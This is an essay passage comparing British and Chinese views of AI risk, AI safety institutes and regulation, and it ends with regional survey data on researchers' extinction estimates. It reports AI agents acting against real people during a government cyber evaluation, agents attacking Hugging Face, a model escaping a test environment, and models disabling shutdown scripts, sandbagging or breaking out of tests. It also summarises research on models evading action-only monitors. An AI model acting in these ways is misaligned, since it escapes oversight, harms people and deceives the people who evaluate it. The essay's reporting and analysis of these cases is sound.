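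Bostrom has since complicated his reputation as a prophet of doom. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without a great medical advance. Suppose a woman can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence, and 1,000 with it if it doesn't kill her. Even with a 90 per cent chance of being killed, she would live 100 more years on average. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing, and it counts only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations, as Bostrom's earlier work encouraged, has much more to lose from extinction and would wait longer.

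### The state as a research laboratory

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had recently called in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". That November, Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named problems of control among the causes. The declaration also covered bias and privacy and did not mention extinction, which probably made it easier to sign.

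The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, whose staff describe it as the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. Geoffrey Irving joined from DeepMind as one of its senior scientists, and Jade Leung, an early member of FHI's governance programme, became its chief technology officer. No other government in this comparison had recruited so directly from its local research community.

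In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The new name suited the government's desire for growth and good relations with the Trump administration. The institute continued its research on loss of control.

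That research has itself caused an accident. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people, in the same episode that involved the agent with the false GitHub identity. The staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. Although the institute's purpose is to test for loss of control, it briefly lost control of its own agents while running only a few of them and under no commercial pressure to hurry. The staff paused the riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of the work about the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

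*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published on 2 December, examined how well people can oversee such agents. A common safeguard is a second AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocks anything harmful. The institute's tests indicated that many of the conditions this safeguard depends on are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and are better able to control what their written reasoning reveals. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often than earlier ones got past a monitor that saw only their actions. These tests measured the models' ability to escape, not their inclination, but a model that tried to escape unprompted would need the same ability.

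### Why Britain has no law on frontier AI

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. The government has no legal right of access to models, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to stop a release. The committee stressed that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The institute agrees, and in October its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

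AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would explore using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). That month, the government also tabled a clause that would allow it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

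On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models and that compulsory testing before release would be counterproductive. Days earlier the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared a regulator would cause the institute to lose its early access to American models. Tallinn, who had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, appeared on the same programme as Reynolds and called for a pause in AI training.

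Reynolds's argument means that Britain's success in testing has become a reason not to regulate. Companies choose to show the institute their models early, so the more ministers value what it learns, the more they stand to lose by annoying the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain. There is some evidence for his view in the European Union, which has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. American companies still sell there, though some products have arrived late. But Britain is a smaller market, so it would have less bargaining power on its own.

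### What DeepMind's leaders think now

Hassabis has never dismissed AI risk, and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In June 2026 he worried about a "race to the bottom" among leading laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that could keep pace, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The next month he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, was probably only a few years away. He proposed an American watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

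By October he seemed less keen on regulation. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview he said that regulating something people do not yet fully understand almost guarantees bad rules, which do more harm than none. 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, also reports that he expected AGI in two to three years. IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) reports that on 1 December he backed Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for action and called AI governance very important.

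These statements can fit together if Hassabis wants experts to judge each model and dislikes detailed laws written in advance. But a body able to slow the whole industry would be a very powerful regulator, and it would have to act on things nobody fully understands. His timetable makes the October objection harder to defend, since waiting for understanding could mean waiting until AGI has arrived. He may also have less control over DeepMind's response, because Koray Kavukcuoglu has taken over the company, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

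Hassabis mostly asks questions about succession. In a passage of his July essay that Reece (2026) quoted, he looks ahead to a world of plenty and asks what will give life purpose and "how might even the human condition itself change". People still live in that future. Sutton has said that people should be proud to be succeeded by AI, but Hassabis has not.

Legg's forecasts have been unusually steady. In 2011 he expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2025 he still gave a basic form of it an even chance by 2028. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which he wrote with Rohin Shah and others at DeepMind, counts permanent harm to humanity among the possible outcomes. It proposes two defences against an AI with the wrong goals. The first is to train the AI well, partly by having AI systems help people find faults in answers too difficult for people to judge alone. The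 second is to treat it as potentially hostile anyway, by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. The AI Security Institute found that this second defence was weakening.

David Silver, Sutton's former student, is closer to Edmonton's research culture. He left DeepMind to start a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton restated the case for learning from experience, but accepted that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also thought that such agents could notice human distress and adjust their goals, so a badly chosen reward need not lead to disaster. This answer is more practical than Sutton's usual ones, but it relies on the agent improving people's lives rather than learning to suppress the signs of distress. Silver has published little about regulation or succession,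 so it is unclear whether he shares Sutton's views on them.

The London evidence only partly supports Knorr Cetina's idea that method shapes outlook. Silver sounds somewhat like the Edmonton researchers, but Legg and Hassabis have warned of catastrophe even though they built their company on reinforcement learning.

### British dissent

In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, that called AI "not an existential threat to humanity". BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the profession did not believe in a nightmare of evil robot overlords. The letter was less dismissive than the headlines, and said AI would be a force for good only "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". The signatories wanted professional standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulators. BCS certifies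 computing professionals, so it had an interest in that remedy. The letter offered little argument about superintelligence, and it is better evidence of what many people in British computing thought than of whether they were right.

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made a more political objection that summer in *New Scientist*. She argued that technology companies' talk of extinction drew attention away from harms the companies were already responsible for. Her argument fits the chief executives better than it fits FHI, which was discussing the danger before DeepMind existed. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and academics complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

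Jack Stilgoe studies science policy at University College London and helped run the university's survey of AI researchers. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he proposed replacing the Turing test of whether a machine can pass for a person with a "Weizenbaum test" of its public value, named after the computer scientist and critic Joseph Weizenbaum. Governments might choose different priorities if they considered whom AI benefits rather than how intelligent it is. But a system could pass the Weizenbaum test for years and still become hard to control, so the test cannot replace the kind that the AI Security Institute runs.

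Neil Lawrence, who holds a Cambridge chair funded by DeepMind, disputes the idea of general intelligence itself. He compares it to an "artificial general vehicle", which makes no sense because the best vehicle depends on the journey. The comparison is a good argument against ranking all minds on a single scale, as Legg's formula does. It is less reassuring about danger, because a machine that was better than people only at hacking and persuasion could still do enormous damage.

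The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, has criticised the government without dismissing its fears about AI. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, Ada's Michael Birtwistle objected that they had dropped bias from the institute's work. Ada had argued in 2024 that laboratory tests reveal too little about the harm models do in use, and that voluntary access to models was not enough. It wanted the institute to have the legal power to block a release. Two years later, the Commons committee found that Britain still lacked that power.

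## Beijing

The Chinese government already has much of the power that the British committee found missing. Since 2023, companies in China have had to satisfy regulators before offering a chatbot to the public, and the regulators look closely at what it will say about politics. The government now also warns that AI could escape human control. Beijing's researchers may therefore be repeating an official view when they talk about loss of control, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are.

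### Laboratories with a national plan

Tsinghua and Peking universities are neighbours in north-west Beijing, close to several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang Bo helped set up Tsinghua's AI group in 1978. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and has trained many of the country's best computer scientists. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit founded in 2018, was among the first organisations in China to build large language models. Zhipu and Moonshot, which now make some of China's strongest models, are also in the city, as are Baidu and ByteDance.

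Beijing's AI researchers share a national plan but are not known for any single method. Zhang Bo wants to combine symbolic rules with learning from data, others copy the structure of the brain, and the companies train language models much as Californians do. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan in July 2017 and set output targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*. China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* lists the plan's principles, which include using the socialist system to concentrate resources on major projects and getting products to market faster.

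Chinese planners gave researchers industrial targets with deadlines, whereas CIFAR gave Hinton time and did not ask for a product. A scientist in Beijing who worries about AI therefore has a strong reason to present the danger as something to manage while development continues.

### What "controllable" means

*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* also warns that AI will affect government management, economic security and social stability, and it calls for the technology's "safe, reliable and controllable development" (translation published by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, 2023).

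"Controllable" (*kekong*) has been a common word in Chinese AI policy ever since. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party is uncontrollable in the first sense, and a foreign chip whose sale Washington can block is uncontrollable in the third. Officials use a different word, *shikong*, for loss of control, as when an AI agent ignores an order to stop. The word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese text on AI "safety" may be about either.

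Political control of AI uses many of the same tools as technical control. A regulator who wants to keep forbidden opinions out of a chatbot has companies filter the training data, test the model before release and monitor how people use it. Each of those steps could also help against a model that hacks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, lists both concerns. It includes "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content could threaten and, a few pages later, the risk of AI "attempting to seize control from humans". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the fear as one of AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". The party distrusts any organisation it doesn't control, so it is easily persuaded that an uncontrolled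 superintelligence would be dangerous.

China's binding AI rules have mostly regulated the text that models produce, but a model can avoid every forbidden subject and still break into a computer. 钟言 (2026) made this point candidly in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even if people could guarantee that every sentence an AI produces is safe, he wrote, it might still combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into something its designers never imagined.

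The word "controllable" also doesn't specify who is in control. A superintelligence that obeyed China's leaders perfectly would be controllable in every sense the planners intended, yet most Chinese people would have no say in what it did. Duvenaud's worry about governments that no longer need their citizens applies especially where citizens cannot vote the government out.

### The Beijing Principles and the red lines

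On 25 May 2019, less than six months after the Montreal Declaration, BAAI and its partners published fifteen principles for AI. Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. Much of the text would have fit in the Montreal Declaration, including its respect for privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. However, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) also encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The Montreal Declaration had no such clause, and Bengio had dismissed the subject as science fiction the year before.

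The clause called for research and "strategic designs" but placed no limits on what the companies endorsing it could build. Still, it shows that Beijing's scientists could discuss superintelligence in an official-looking document more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

Scientists went much further on 10 and 11 March 2024, when BAAI helped to host the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Yao signed the resulting statement along with Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wrote that AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

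1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
3. substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register the largest training runs and close their markets to countries that did not enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross those lines. The statement also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

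*AI Safety in China #13* (Concordia AI, 2024) reports that 24 experts signed the statement, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, and Li Hang of ByteDance. Neither Zhang nor Li had expressed much concern about such risks before, and the statement did not commit their companies to anything. Chinese officials attended the meeting, and the *Financial Times*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took their attendance as tacit endorsement.

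Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That goal is hard to reconcile with the first line, which Zhang signed and which requires both human approval and human assistance. Zhipu's managers could give the approval, but a model that fully trained itself would have little human assistance.

### Loss of control becomes an official subject

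TC260's experts first wrote about AI seizing control in September 2024. They placed it last in their list of risks, after discrimination and disruption of the "traditional social order", and described it as a future possibility. A year later they expanded the scenario, writing that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, acquire resources, replicate itself and end up "vying with humanity for control", in China Daily's translation. This time they also proposed countermeasures, including circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages.

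Neither framework is binding, but Sheehan and Singer thought the 2025 version was meant mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly, meeting a week later, would have been a more natural venue for impressing a foreign audience. Within four months of the first framework, the committee had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it.

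The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September, two days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. It describes models that kept working after an order to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. In the preface, the drafters write that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and ask whether its development might go beyond what people can foresee and control. Two years earlier they had treated loss of control as speculation. They now list observed behaviour, but still call innovation the "first priority".

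Regulators have also issued guidelines for AI agents. Since May 2026, they have asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and have said that users should have final authority over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but China, unlike Amodei, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

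In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control", and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Arcesati believes this was the first time he had publicly applied *shikong* (loss of control) to AI, but she was less sure that he meant by the term what safety researchers mean. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech had treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power.

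Four months later the journal was more explicit. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

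The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. The essay recommends that countries build trust by starting with subjects on which they hardly disagree, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also recommends that each state choose its own way of regulating AI and that none use national security as an excuse for export controls. Starting small may be realistic, since China and the United States trust each other little. But if AI might soon threaten human survival, such cooperation will reduce the danger only if it quickly leads to agreements on harder subjects. Donald Trump said after meeting Xi on 19 November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's account of the meeting gave few details.

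China has not yet passed its broader AI law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that research on the law was accelerating, and in November the economic planning agency promised to speed up legislation. One draft, published in 2024 by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and other legal scholars, would require developers to register "critical AI systems" and test them every year, but would exempt free open-source models. Chinese companies have given away many of their best models, so this exemption could leave some of the most capable systems outside the law.

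None of these officials wants to slow down. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. 钟言 wrote that people must not respond to the risk by refusing to develop AI. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's market-led approach and lack of attention to safety. A few weeks later Kimi K3, a model made by Moonshot in Beijing, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so the problem is evidently not limited to American models.

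### What Beijing's scientists think

Yao has been one of the plainest speakers on AI risk. In June 2025 he warned that large models will deceive people once the models are intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks". The quotations appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development and has an interest in finding Chinese support for one, but Yao's signature on the red lines also suggests that he takes these risks seriously.

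Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who became a dean at Tsinghua, has called for a minimum share of AI research spending to go to safety. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, made a similar proposal in 2024. He said that makers of nuclear plant equipment spend 95 per cent of their research budgets on safety, and asked for at least 10 or 15 per cent in AI because the technology might lead to human extinction. Both men had signed a statement that asked for a third, but perhaps they thought a smaller figure was more likely to be accepted.

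Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, approaches AI risk as a public policy scholar. He separates everyday risks, which each country can govern for itself, from a few "bottom lines" that need global rules. He compares these bottom lines to safety in civil aviation. Even countries that disagree about almost everything want planes to land safely at each other's airports, and Xue thinks their shared interest in keeping general AI under human control is just as obvious. But people could learn from plane crashes because they were frequent, visible and limited in scale, whereas a first serious loss of control over AI might be none of these.

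The views of Huang Tiejun of Peking University, BAAI's chairman, are harder to classify. In 2015 he published an article arguing that nothing fundamental prevents a machine "superbrain" from surpassing the human one. He hoped that it would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity could merge into its "even more magnificent" evolution. This hope resembles Sutton's, though Huang admitted that nobody yet knew "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of general AI, and in 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. By 2025 he preferred to accelerate defences, saying that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

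*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which traces Huang's views over the decade, finds the 2021 paper confused in places. The 2021 paper uses "consciousness" both for something that would make AI easier to understand and something that would help it evade control. It suggests giving AI human values through simulated evolution, but adds that this would be extremely difficult. Such papers are evidence of early concern more than of a worked-out plan. Huang's picture of the distant future is also ambiguous. AI would guard civilisation and expand it into space, but the machines would then have most of the universe, while humans "watch over" the earth.

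Zhang Bo has said that machines can't become intelligent if they obey people completely, because they need some freedom and initiative. He also said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI, even though its intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could reliably predict what neural networks would do. Zhang benefits if customers worry, because he is chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems.

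Song-Chun Zhu is Beijing's best-known critic of the language models themselves. He left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He thinks intelligence means doing many tasks with little data, as a child does, while today's models need enormous amounts of data for a narrower kind of skill. His institute's showpiece is Tong Tong, a virtual little girl with built-in needs and values who decides for herself what to do. In an experiment his team published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, robots scouted a map for a person and had to work out from the person's feedback whether speed, exploration or collecting resources mattered most. The robots also explained their choices, so each side learned about the other. The experiment applied Russell's idea that machines should be unsure what people want, but in a game with only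 a few possible goals.

Zhu, who has not focused on extinction, has urged China's political advisory body to treat general AI as the equivalent of the atomic bomb and satellite programmes of the 1960s, which built the country's prestige. He wanted the state to build general AI, whereas Americans who compare AI to the bomb usually want to contain it. His view resembles the one Jasanoff and Kim found in South Korea, where people had associated nuclear power with development.

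### Living with machines

Zeng Yi of the Academy of Sciences, who led the drafting of the Beijing Principles, has given the fullest Chinese answer to the question of succession. He wants humans and AI to live in symbiosis. He told Xinhua that he hoped for "harmony and optimal symbiosis" (*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019), though he was then speaking of cooperation between institutions and countries. He has since applied the idea to machines. In a talk with slides titled *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he distinguishes three things that AI could become: a tool, a partner, or a competitor and enemy. He associates the last with most Western countries, though Sutton and Larry Page do not see AI as an enemy.

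Zeng thinks red lines are only a passive defence. He also distrusts "value alignment", in which engineers fit a machine to human preferences from outside, and wants machines that are moral by themselves. He took inspiration from Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher who died in 1529 and taught that people are born knowing good from evil and must act on that knowledge. Zeng would start by giving a machine a sense of self. A robot that can tell itself from others might learn to model what they feel, then to share it, and finally to help them even against its own interests. His group has built robots that recognise themselves in a mirror, and one that reproduces the rubber-hand illusion, in which a person who sees a fake hand stroked in time with their own begins to feel that it is theirs.

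The later steps are much harder than the first, because understanding what other people feel doesn't guarantee concern for them. A swindler uses that understanding against people. Bengio would object to giving a machine a self at all, because it would then have something to protect, and his Scientist AI is an attempt to build a machine without one. Zeng could answer that a machine without a self has no reason to care about anybody. Hinton's proposal to give machines maternal instincts relies on the same idea. Neither Zeng nor Hinton knows how to make a machine's concern for people last once it can change its own goals.

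Zeng does not trust goodwill alone, and says in his slides that people must not give up "meaningful and sufficient human control". According to MIRI, he told the UN Security Council in 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He has also said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. These fears are difficult to reconcile with partnership. People would not be equal partners with an AI they could switch off, and without that power they would depend on the AI wanting the symbiosis to continue.

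Unlike Bengio, Zeng also asks humans to change their values to suit a society shared with artificial beings. He expects this to be harder than aligning AI, because people adapt slowly. Readers who fear succession may find this alarming, since AI would already have the leading role if humans had to adjust to it. Zeng presumably means that people would become more generous, and he mentions both Confucian harmony and the African idea of *ubuntu*, that a person exists through other people. Chinese tradition does not necessarily lead to his conclusion, however. Huang, also in Beijing, hoped that humans would merge with the superbrain, and Xi has called AI a tool.

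### Shanghai's separate role

Much of the practical work on AI safety in China happens in Shanghai. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced some of the country's best tests for dangerous abilities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, who spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, argues for what he calls the AI-45° Law. It holds that progress should follow the diagonal of a graph with a system's abilities on one axis and its safety on the other, though nobody has a unit for either axis. SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's attempt to build a model that is safe from the start, uses training methods similar to those of other language models.

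The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has hosted famous declarations but published comparatively little safety research. The difference between Beijing and Shanghai, two cities under one government, is consistent with AnnaLee Saxenian's argument that regional cultures can differ within a country. Shanghai has also become China's main venue for AI diplomacy. Xi Jinping spoke there, the new World AI Cooperation Organization has its headquarters there, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met there in July 2025. Richard Sutton also gave his talks on AI successors in Shanghai.

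### Conviction or official language

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum as Arcesati, attributes the government's new tone to the progress of Chinese models. She says officials saw the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged, and take those dangers more seriously now that the models are near the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, because a government that wants to lead the world on AI also gains from sharing the world's concerns.

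The scientists' record is easier to judge, because their remarks about AI risk predate similar official language. Huang wrote about devils in 2015, and Zeng's drafters mentioned superintelligence in 2019. The first state-guided framework to describe AI seizing control came out in 2024, and Xi did not publicly use *shikong* ("loss of control") about AI until 2026. Influence therefore seems to have flowed at least partly from the researchers to the state. Many of Huang's, Zhou's and Zhang Bo's remarks were also made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to deceive foreigners.

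That evidence is weaker from July 2026, because once the president has warned of loss of control, a professor can safely repeat the warning but might take a risk by calling it nonsense. A scientist's statement from 2019 or 2021 is therefore stronger evidence than a similar one made now. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat messages they were told to promote. They have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Some may also talk about safety to join an international group of scientists seen as farsighted, a temptation that scientists in Toronto also face.

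Censorship probably hides both criticism of the government's approach to AI and doubts about AI's dangers. No prominent figure in Beijing demands that the government stop frontier AI, as Krueger demands of his own, and academics have little room to criticise the state's use of AI for surveillance. Public sceptics of extinction risk are also hard to find. 钟言 quoted a Frenchman, Yann LeCun, for the view that fears of AI are exaggerated. Company leaders may hold a milder form of that view. Jacquesthibs has the impression that they expect human-level AI but do not yet think much about superintelligence, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Surveys, such as the one of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, partly avoid the problem of censorship.

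Polls showing that Chinese people think AI is beneficial may be poor evidence that they are calm about its risks. More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45 per cent of Americans, according to figures quoted by Asterisk. The magazine's essay connects this with the 1990s, when state companies laid off more than 24 million workers and officials described the change as inevitable. Censors have since suppressed much of the record. People learned to board every "last bus" for fear of missing it, so someone who calls AI beneficial may mean that she is afraid to be without it. The essay does not prove that this fear explains the polls, since many Chinese people also have good reason to like technology that has improved their lives.

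Government spending provides little evidence of deep official concern about AI safety, and spending is harder to fake than speech. Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the six months before May 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). But in March that year, the main state science fund offered only about 38 million yuan, roughly US$5 million, for a programme on general AI methods in which safety was just one topic. Concordia AI found that the safety projects described in the programme had hardly changed since 2022 and dealt mostly with older security problems, such as poisoned training data. The government may be spending more now. A clearer sign of its convictions will be whether the coming law restrains the strongest Chinese models, including those that companies give away, when doing so would slow China's growth.

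## What surveys of researchers show by region

Hinton, Sutton and Zeng Yi are unusual, and their opinions are a poor guide to what their thousands of less prominent colleagues think. Most of those surveyed see at least a small risk of catastrophe, but few name extinction as their main worry, and the region where they studied makes only a modest difference to their answers.

### Researchers educated in Asia

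*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes a survey sent in October 2023 to everyone the team could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. About 18,500 invitations arrived and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. The team offered US$50 for a reply and kept the invitation vague, so that people already worried about AI would not be the most likely to answer. Four of the seven authors worked for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy paid for the survey. The survey therefore comes from the Bay Area's safety community, one of the groups being compared.

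The team asked about extinction in three ways, and nobody answered more than one version.

| What might happen | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

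The median is the middle answer, and the means are higher because a minority gave very high figures. The second row describes one way the event in the first row could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the people asked about it gave a median twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the team assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have agreed. Mentioning a loss of control seems to have made extinction easier to imagine.

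The medians for the first two versions had been the same in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, although far fewer people answered then. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds between the two surveys, but the typical researcher apparently did not, even though the group's forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

When Grace and her co-authors sorted the answers about extinction by where respondents had taken their first degree, the median was 10 per cent for Asia and 5 per cent for both North America and Europe. Respondents also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, and those educated in Asia gave more weight to good outcomes. Their median answers were 15 per cent for "extremely good" and 30 per cent for "on balance good", compared with 10 and 25 per cent for those educated in North America.

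These answers are compatible, because a person can move probability from the middling outcomes to both extremes. Among all respondents, 64 per cent gave some chance to both the best and the worst outcome. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction. Respondents educated in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than others did. This may partly explain their answers, since someone who expects very powerful AI soon has reason to give more probability to both very good and very bad outcomes.

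On the question with five outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in every region, so the survey does not show that researchers educated in Asia are twice as afraid. People also answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. Across the three versions in the table, the median doubled even though the share of people who answered 10 per cent or more ranged only from 41 to 51 per cent. Answers varied far more within the whole group than between regions, with the middle half of the answers to the first version covering 19 percentage points.

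Many researchers educated in Asia work elsewhere. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, of whom 39 per cent had taken their first degree in Asia but only 12 per cent worked there. More than half worked in North America. Someone who studied at Tsinghua and then spent ten years at Google in California would count as Asian in a comparison by first degree. If such a comparison measures the influence of a place at all, it measures the influence of where people grew up and began to study, which may be far from the research community they later joined.

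### A probability or a worry

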